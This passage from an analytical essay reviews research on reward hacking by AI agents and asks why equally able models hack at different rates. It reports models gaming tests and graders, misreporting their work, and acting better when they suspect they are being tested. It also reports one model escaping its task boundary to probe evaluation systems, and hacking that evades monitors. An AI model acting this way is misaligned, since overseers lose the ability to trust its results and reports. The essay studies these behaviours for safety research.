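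Selection could also explain some of the repetition. Suppose a model explores the files in half of its series and hacks every game in those series, but never hacks in the others. Its overall hack rate would be 50%, but its hack rate after a first hack would be 100%, even if the first hack had no influence on the later ones. Moving the answer file after the first hack would help separate these explanations. A model that was only saving effort would have to reassess whether searching was worth it, while one with a habit would go looking for the file.

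### Reasoning training

Reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length may make them more inclined to hack in general. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested this in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, using eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an agent had to complete several written tasks, but one task file was empty and the grader checked only the format of the answers.

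In four pairs of open models compared before and after reasoning training, the hack rate was higher after training in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase would take a hack rate from 10% to 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair of OLMo models, where the earlier version had already learned from reasoning written by other models.

On average, the hack rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All the models had trained on coding problems, so they may have learned exploits in training and reused them on similar tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine how much of the increase came from such exploits and how much from the general style of reasoning that this training produces.

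Greater ability probably explains part of the increase too. The researchers chose exploits that needed little skill, so that the results would mainly reflect propensity to hack. But before reasoning training, some models had trouble making progress on the more complicated tasks and so could not hack them. For those models, the training made exploits easier as well as reducing any reluctance to hack.

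Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect than training it to reason. All six models tested hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models hacked at their highest or joint-highest rate when they did not reason at all.

Thaman's results fit the idea that reasoning training matters. Among models from the same company, those with more of it hacked more. The hack rate was 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3. It was 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The stronger reasoning models were usually also more capable, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of reasoning training from that of capability. But reasoning training does not always lead to frequent hacking. Thaman notes that the Claude 4.5 models, which did not hack at all on the standard tasks,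 were also trained with reinforcement learning.

### Models that aim at the grader

Besides specific exploits, reinforcement learning may also teach a model the broader strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model might hack without seeking reward, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model will behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

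A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often they used list comprehensions:

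grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, zero for one that ignores both the grader and the users, and −100 for one that always follows the users. A loop and a list comprehension take almost the same effort to write, so a difference in effort cannot explain a large gap.

The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four test environments.

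They then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training. The models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences among the other parties changed much less.

The same happened when honesty was at stake. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

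| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because both drew attention to honesty. So the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that the research group Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. On the list-comprehension choice, the average grader gap rose after that training from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, which suggests the models had learned to please the grader more generally.

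If equally able models differ in how much they seek reward, they could hack at different rates even when the exploit takes the same effort. The study does not show that this explains the differences between released models. Its evidence on how reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, before any safety training. Its evidence linking hacking to the grader gap comes from two deliberately trained models.

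### Safety training

Equally able models may also hack at different rates because developers have trained some of them not to hack. Beigi and colleagues found that three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, reached similar hack rates of 45–50% by the end of reinforcement learning. Base models have had no post-training before this training, so the similar rates fit the idea that differences between models come mainly from post-training. They also report that instruction tuning seemed to help models understand how to exploit the evaluator, while safety behaviour partly kept them from doing so.

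However, models of similar size and training can still hack at different rates, as Khalifa and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models did.

The low hack rates of many Claude models fit the idea that safety training suppresses hacking. Claude models never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment, and they had the lowest rates among the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested. But in *BAITBENCH*, where a shortcut in the data raised the public test score, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hack rate of the seven agents, at 76.1%. It hacked in 73.3% of runs when the prompt warned against exploiting leaked or duplicated data.

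The software that connects the models to their tools does not seem to explain this result. When Prasad and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic's own software to a shared system, its hack rate fell only from 71.1% to 67.0%. Sonnet also showed awareness of the problem in every run that both judges called a hack, so failing to notice it does not explain the hacks either. Claude models may have learned in safety training to avoid familiar kinds of cheating, such as editing tests, but not to avoid a statistical shortcut. Confirming this would require Anthropic's training data.

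### Hacking on tasks the model can solve

Models sometimes hack on tasks they can solve, as o3 did in Thaman's log task. The exploit there took less work than the real solution, so this is consistent with the view that models hack when hacking is easier. But it counts against the narrower claim that models hack only when they would otherwise fail.

Thaman's hardening results suggest that the log task was not an isolated case. Making exploits harder lowered the average hack rate by 5.7 points but the success rate by only 0.4. If every prevented hack had been the model's only way to pass, the success rate would also have fallen by 5.7 points. So in most of these cases, the model either solved the task honestly instead or had been failing even with the exploit. Some exploits were useless because Thaman graded the work on hidden data. The published averages do not show how often each outcome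 occurred.

Gui relays a contrary finding from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Most of one leading model's successes on a coding benchmark came from retrieving the published fix, and its score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web. The model apparently used the exploit on many tasks it could not solve.

The models in *Steering RL Training* wrote a correct solution and still replaced the tests. The hack saved them no work, so a habit from training explains it better than effort does.

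Some studies cannot detect when a model exploits a loophole in a task it also solves, because their definition of a hack excludes those responses. Wang and colleagues, for example, count a response as a hack only if it would fail without the loophole.

### Can aversion rescue the cost account?

A defender of the cost account can reply that models differ in their aversion to exploits. If *A* is the extra effort a model will make to avoid an exploit, it hacks when

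exploit effort + *A* < solution effort

A model with a high *A* hacks only when the exploit saves a lot of work, so two equally able models can have very different hack rates. Harder tasks should still make both hack more. This fits Thaman's comparison of standard and hard tasks, in which all 13 models hacked more on the hard ones and their order hardly changed.

This reply makes the theory harder to test. If a researcher infers each model's aversion, *A*, from its hack rate on the standard tasks, the 13 values of *A* will fit the 13 hack rates whatever those rates are. Only the hard tasks then test the theory, and only weakly. A fall in any model's hack rate on the hard tasks, or a large change in the models' order, would have counted against the theory, but the sizes of the increases would not.

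A stricter test is whether the same aversion predicts a model's behaviour with other exploits. Four models took part in both Roth and colleagues' games and *BAITBENCH*:

| Model | Read a hidden answer | Used a planted bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Used a shortcut in *BAITBENCH* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 50.0% |
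| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 20.8% |

Sonnet had the lowest rate of reading the opponent's instructions but the highest hack rate in *BAITBENCH*. If each model had one fixed aversion to hacking and the costs were the same for all four, their order would be the same in every column. Some differences could be due to chance, since the rates for the planted bug come from only about 25 runs per model. Kimi's rate in *BAITBENCH* is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the remaining runs, its hack rate was 46.8%.

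The models may also differ in how easily they find each exploit. A defender of the theory could allow for that, or give each model a separate aversion to each kind of exploit. But with enough adjustable values, the theory would fit any table of hack rates and predict nothing.

Models also respond differently to a possible penalty. In half of the attempts, Ozer and Nti told the models that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95% to 43% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97% to 75%, while the rates of the three other models that cheated barely changed. The cost account can explain this only if models differ in their sensitivity to detection as well as in their aversion to cheating.

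Aversion to cheating can explain hack rates only if researchers can measure it without using those rates. Asking the models does not work. Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 workplace dilemmas that offered a shortcut. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 never chose the shortcut, yet on the coding tasks GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 86% of the time and Kimi K3 69%, while both Claude models cheated 0% of the time.

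The grader gap is more promising, because it comes from choices that involve no exploit and almost no difference in effort. If researchers measured it in several equally able models, they could predict which would hack most in a new environment. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a small gap might only mean the model had not absorbed the invented documents.

Researchers could also measure a model's aversion to hacking directly, in units of effort. They could give it a task with a known exploit and lengthen the genuine solution step by step until the model switches to the exploit. Suppose one model switches when the exploit saves four tool calls and another when it saves 20. On a different task where the exploit saves ten calls, the first should hack and the second should not. If such predictions held across many tasks, aversion would be a real property of each model, and comparing the effort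 of the exploit with that of the real solution would explain why equally able models hack at different rates, as well as why a given model hacks more on harder tasks. If the predictions failed, harder tasks might still lead a given model to hack more, but the comparison could not predict how much a new model will hack.

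## Whether newer models hack less or hack elsewhere

On a fixed benchmark, a newer model's hack rate can fall just because the model gets stuck less often. As an invented example, suppose a model hacks on 1% of its attempts at tasks it can solve and 20% of its attempts at tasks it can't. If it can solve 40% of a benchmark, its overall hack rate is

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%

A successor with the same habits that can solve 80% of the benchmark has a hack rate of 4.8%.

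A steady rate can be just as misleading. If the successor can solve 80% of the old benchmark and still hacks on 12.4% of it, it must be hacking on 58% of the tasks it can't solve, nearly three times as often as the older model:

| Model | Benchmark | Tasks it can solve | Hack rate on the other tasks | Overall hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Old | 40% | 20% | 12.4% |
| Newer, same habits | Old | 80% | 20% | 4.8% |
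| Newer, same habits | Harder | 40% | 20% | 12.4% |
| Newer, hacks more when stuck | Old | 80% | 58% | 12.4% |

### Contest problems

The decline in hacking that Gabor and colleagues saw among Anthropic's reasoning models on EvilGenie may be of this kind. They tested ten models, including Claude models from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4.7 and OpenAI models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model ran in the same agent software and had ten minutes per problem. Across all ten models, the hack rate showed no significant trend over time, but models that solved more problems generally hacked less.

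Nine of the 154 problems have faulty tests, which reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. In a few cases, the expected output is so arbitrary that a model can hardly pass without hardcoding it or changing the tests. Better programming helps little on these problems, so a fall in hacking on them is more likely to reflect a change in behaviour. Anthropic's reasoning models did hack less on them as they became more capable, but with only nine problems, a single hack moves the rate by 11 percentage points.

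The same nine problems show that a model with a low average hack rate can still hack often on some problems. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers to one of the 145 well-posed problems and four of the nine flawed ones. It had a high genuine solve rate on the well-posed problems and hacked far more often on the flawed ones, where ordinary solutions tended to fail. These hacks may be fairly mild, since the hardcoded answer is often valid and the tests reject other valid answers. Gabor and colleagues suggest this is one reason GPT-5 hacked so much more here than on the LiveCodeBench problems that were altered for ImpossibleBench to require wrong answers.

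The ten-minute limit may also have kept the hack rate down, because some runs could have ended before the model detected that it was stuck. METR gave GPT-5 longer and more complex tasks and found hacks in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%), compared with 0.7% on EvilGenie's well-posed problems.

### Everyday tasks

The lowest recent hack rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. These are some of the results, including several that Faisal reports:

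| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cawley's headline refers to "complex tasks", but Gray Swan calls them "ordinary tasks". In one scenario, an agent must free up space in a build cache shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An honest agent could presumably have deleted something else or reported the problem, and neither should be difficult for a leading model. If the other scenarios are similar, the benchmark measures how agents behave when they can easily do the work honestly. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would then be good news about everyday use but weak evidence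 about tasks near the limit of its ability.

The task matters for this family of models. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, used a chess engine in all 20 of Hoang's original games. It had little chance of winning them by its own play, though unclear rules probably also contributed to its use of the engine.

If the scenarios are easy, greater ability is also a poor explanation for the differences between models. If Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had the same habits and differed only in how often they got stuck, Opus 5 would have to get stuck at least 3.4 times as often to produce their rates of 14.1% and 4.1%. That seems unlikely on everyday tasks, so Opus 5.5 probably behaves better. The evidence is not conclusive, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and at the upper end the ratio would be only 1.8.

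An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the hacking happens. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Opus 5.5. If that scenario were the hardest, the low average would hide the pattern we would expect if models cheat because an exploit takes less effort than a real solution.

### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran more demanding cybersecurity tests, which it described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* in July 2026. In each task, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack and how. Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task or probing the evaluation software for the answer.

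All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, with 475 runs per model. AISI used a language model to monitor the runs for attempts, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

These results are consistent with Gray Swan's. The models AISI names, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, are older than those with the lowest rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. AISI's tasks also require a model to break into some systems but not others, which makes crossing a boundary easier than in most office work.

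Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that training methods, including alignment training, strongly influence cheating. But if more capable models also solved more tasks honestly, they could have hacked more often on the rest while their overall rate stayed flat, as in the last row of the invented example. AISI does not break down its rates by difficulty or by whether the model solved the task, so its results don't show whether this happened.

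In one incident, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it had no solution, and the model kept trying to cheat. It eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. This is what one would expect if being stuck leads to more extreme exploits, but it is a single case that AISI picked out because it was striking.

### Less strain

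Some writers argue that a model hacks because training has put it under strain, and that a more capable model would be under less strain. *We need to RL less*, a forum post from August 2026, collects several versions of this idea. A user called jacob wondered whether the amount of reinforcement learning that made Claude Fable so capable would make a smaller model anxious. Another user, j⧉nus, compared the older Claude 3 Opus to a child who is too clever for school, never has to worry about grades, and is free to develop in other ways.

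The post argues that heavy training on very hard tasks removes this freedom. A model that can barely do a task does worse if it cares about anything except the score, so training replaces its other values with an obsession with completing the task. The post also quotes 1a3orn's argument, based on research at Anthropic, that repeated failure at a seemingly impossible task activates an internal pattern that works somewhat like desperation and is linked to hacking. Developers prefer tasks that the model usually fails, so 1a3orn expects the pattern to be active during much of training.

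If a model hacks only because an exploit takes less effort, it should stop when the real solution becomes easy enough, but if training on tasks it struggled with has changed the model's goals, it may keep hacking on tasks it now finds easy. Gray Swan's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash would fit such a lasting habit, though they don't show where the habit came from.

Greater capability won't necessarily reduce the strain, because developers replace tasks as the model masters them. In j⧉nus's comparison, the clever child keeps moving up to a harder class. The post describes the leading models of summer 2026 as very prone to reward hacking, despite their greater ability. It therefore recommends changing the training, for example by choosing tasks that the model passes about once in four tries.

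Several commenters doubted that developers would accept the loss in capability. One suggested avoiding it by training on more of the easier tasks, and gave an example with invented numbers. In the example, a task that the model passes 1.5% of the time adds ten times as much capability as one it passes 25% of the time, but a hundred times as much misalignment. Training on ten times as many of the easier tasks would then give the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. It is unknown whether real tasks have anything like these proportions.

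The evidence for this view is thin. The comparison with Claude 3 Opus rests on impressions of one model, which differs from its successors in many other ways. Researchers could test the view by training two copies of the same model, one on tasks it often passes and one on tasks it rarely passes, until they were equally capable. If strain in training causes hacking, the copy trained on harder tasks should hack more, even on new tasks that both can solve. They would have to remove exploits from both sets of training tasks, since otherwise the copy with the harder tasks would also get more practice at hacking.

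### Safety training

The ranking of companies by how much their models hack gives some support to the view that safety training has worked. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the most hacking in Grok 4 and the least in Claude models. Months later, Gray Swan tested newer models on different tasks and found that the seven with the lowest hack rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Grok 4.7 had one of the highest. Ability alone is unlikely to explain such large differences on everyday tasks, so training methods probably matter. These methods include both fixing the training tasks and teaching models not to cheat, and either could lower the hack rate.

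OpenAI's models may have improved recently, but the two results that suggest this come from different sets of tasks. According to Rogero, METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model tested with the same setup. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. METR's suite includes long tasks that are hard even for leading models, while Gray Swan's tasks are ordinary. Running both models on both sets would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

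An agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat more often when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Even agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

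The cost argument can explain part of this, because an agent that sees a working exploit no longer has to find one. It doesn't explain as well why most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which should have looked like wasted effort. Vaid's results suggest that the example itself makes cheating seem more acceptable or normal. Safety training that works for single agents may therefore be less effective in groups.

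### Hacking that tests miss

A lower measured rate could also mean that models recognise tests or hack in less obvious ways. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) reports results from HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie on Gray Swan's benchmark.

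On one of the few HoneyBench tasks where Fable 5.2 cheated often, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rates changed as follows:

| Model | Original prompt | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The task and the exploit were the same with both prompts, so a difference in effort can't explain the fall. Fable 5.2 may behave better when it believes someone is testing it. Or it may have read the line as a hint to be careful, which would be less worrying. Even without the line, its rate was well below Fable 5.1's, so recognising an announced test doesn't explain the whole improvement, though the model may have recognised the test unaided in some of those runs.

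Fable 5.2 also cheated on a Terminal-Bench task that had a flawed grader but wasn't designed to tempt models into cheating. peralice had raised the target score to make it hard to reach. The model moved much of the work outside the timed part of the program and tuned its solution to the test data. In some HoneyBench runs, it described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in the code. Its account was so convincing that peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged honest work. The experiments were tentative and took a few days, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 avoids obvious traps more than it avoids cheating in general.

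Anthropic's own audits also show more awareness of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares how often a model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made. This happened in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without such an estimate, the figures can't be used to correct a hack rate. The audits also covered behaviour in general, not just reward hacking.

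If developers penalise every hack that a monitor catches, the model can learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT to avoid this. When a monitor detects a hack, GRAFT confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this prevented hacks that the monitors had missed as well as those they had caught. The experiments didn't test whether undetected hacking has grown in the leading models, and developers can't find that out with a monitor that misses the same hacks.

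Reading a model's reasoning or asking it about its behaviour helps only partly. In AISI's tests, models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Comparing models at equal solve rates

To separate these explanations, researchers could compare models on tasks that are equally hard for each of them. They would first remove the exploits from a wide range of tasks and have each model attempt every task many times to measure how often it solves each one. They would then restore the exploits, run the models again and count how often they hack. Finally, they would group the tasks by each model's own solve rate without exploits and compare an older and a newer model from the same developer within each group, even though the two models' tasks would often differ.

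The explanations predict different results:

| If newer models | Hack rate on a fixed benchmark | Hack rate at equal genuine solve rates |
|---|---|---|
| get stuck less often, with the same habits | Falls | Stays the same |
| are less willing to hack | Falls | Falls |
| find more exploits | Rises or falls | Rises |
| hack in ways that the test misses | Falls | Appears to fall |

Telling every model in the test where the exploit is would remove differences in how easily they find it. Running some tasks in settings that look like real work, and automatically recording every access to the planted exploit, would show whether an apparent fall in hacking was real. The test would not distinguish the effect of safety training from that of less strain in training, because both would make a model less willing to hack.

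The number of attempts matters most on hard tasks. A model that genuinely solves a task 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 of 16 attempts, so researchers would often mistake a task at the edge of its ability for an impossible one. With 64 attempts, the chance is under 4%. To distinguish a hack rate of 10% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 200 attempts per model in each group, and more if attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

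No published study has done all of this, but several have done parts of it. Thaman contrasts ImpossibleBench, which tests whether models cheat when no solution exists, with the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which tests whether they cheat when honest solutions are available. The two benchmarks cover both ends of the range, but they use different tasks and exploits, so their cheating rates don't form a single curve.

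Anthropic's system cards compare how often successive models hack on impossible coding problems. When told not to hack, Opus 4.7 did so much less often than Opus 4.6, but without that instruction the two hacked equally often. So if Opus 4.7 hacks less on ordinary benchmarks, part of the reason could be that it gets stuck less often.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The security company Dreadnode audited all 1,518 runs to separate genuine solutions from cheating. With the basic prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Adding stricter rules cut the measured tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more.

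The 26.1% is probably lower than the share of tasks the models could solve without cheating, because a model that cheats straight away doesn't try to solve the task. Suppose a model can solve 10 of 20 tasks but cheats on 4 of those 10. Its measured solve rate would be 30% instead of 50%. The runs with the strictest prompt would give a better estimate for models that obeyed it. But Kouremetis ran each model only once per task and prompt, and eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt.

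Roth and colleagues' Terminal Bench experiment, which included a folder of planted answers, comes closest in design to a test of whether newer models hack less. To make it one, researchers would need to run an older and a newer model from the same developer many times per task, both with the folder forbidden and with only a general warning. They would also need harder tasks, because a strong model that solves nearly all 89 tasks could get stuck on too few of them.
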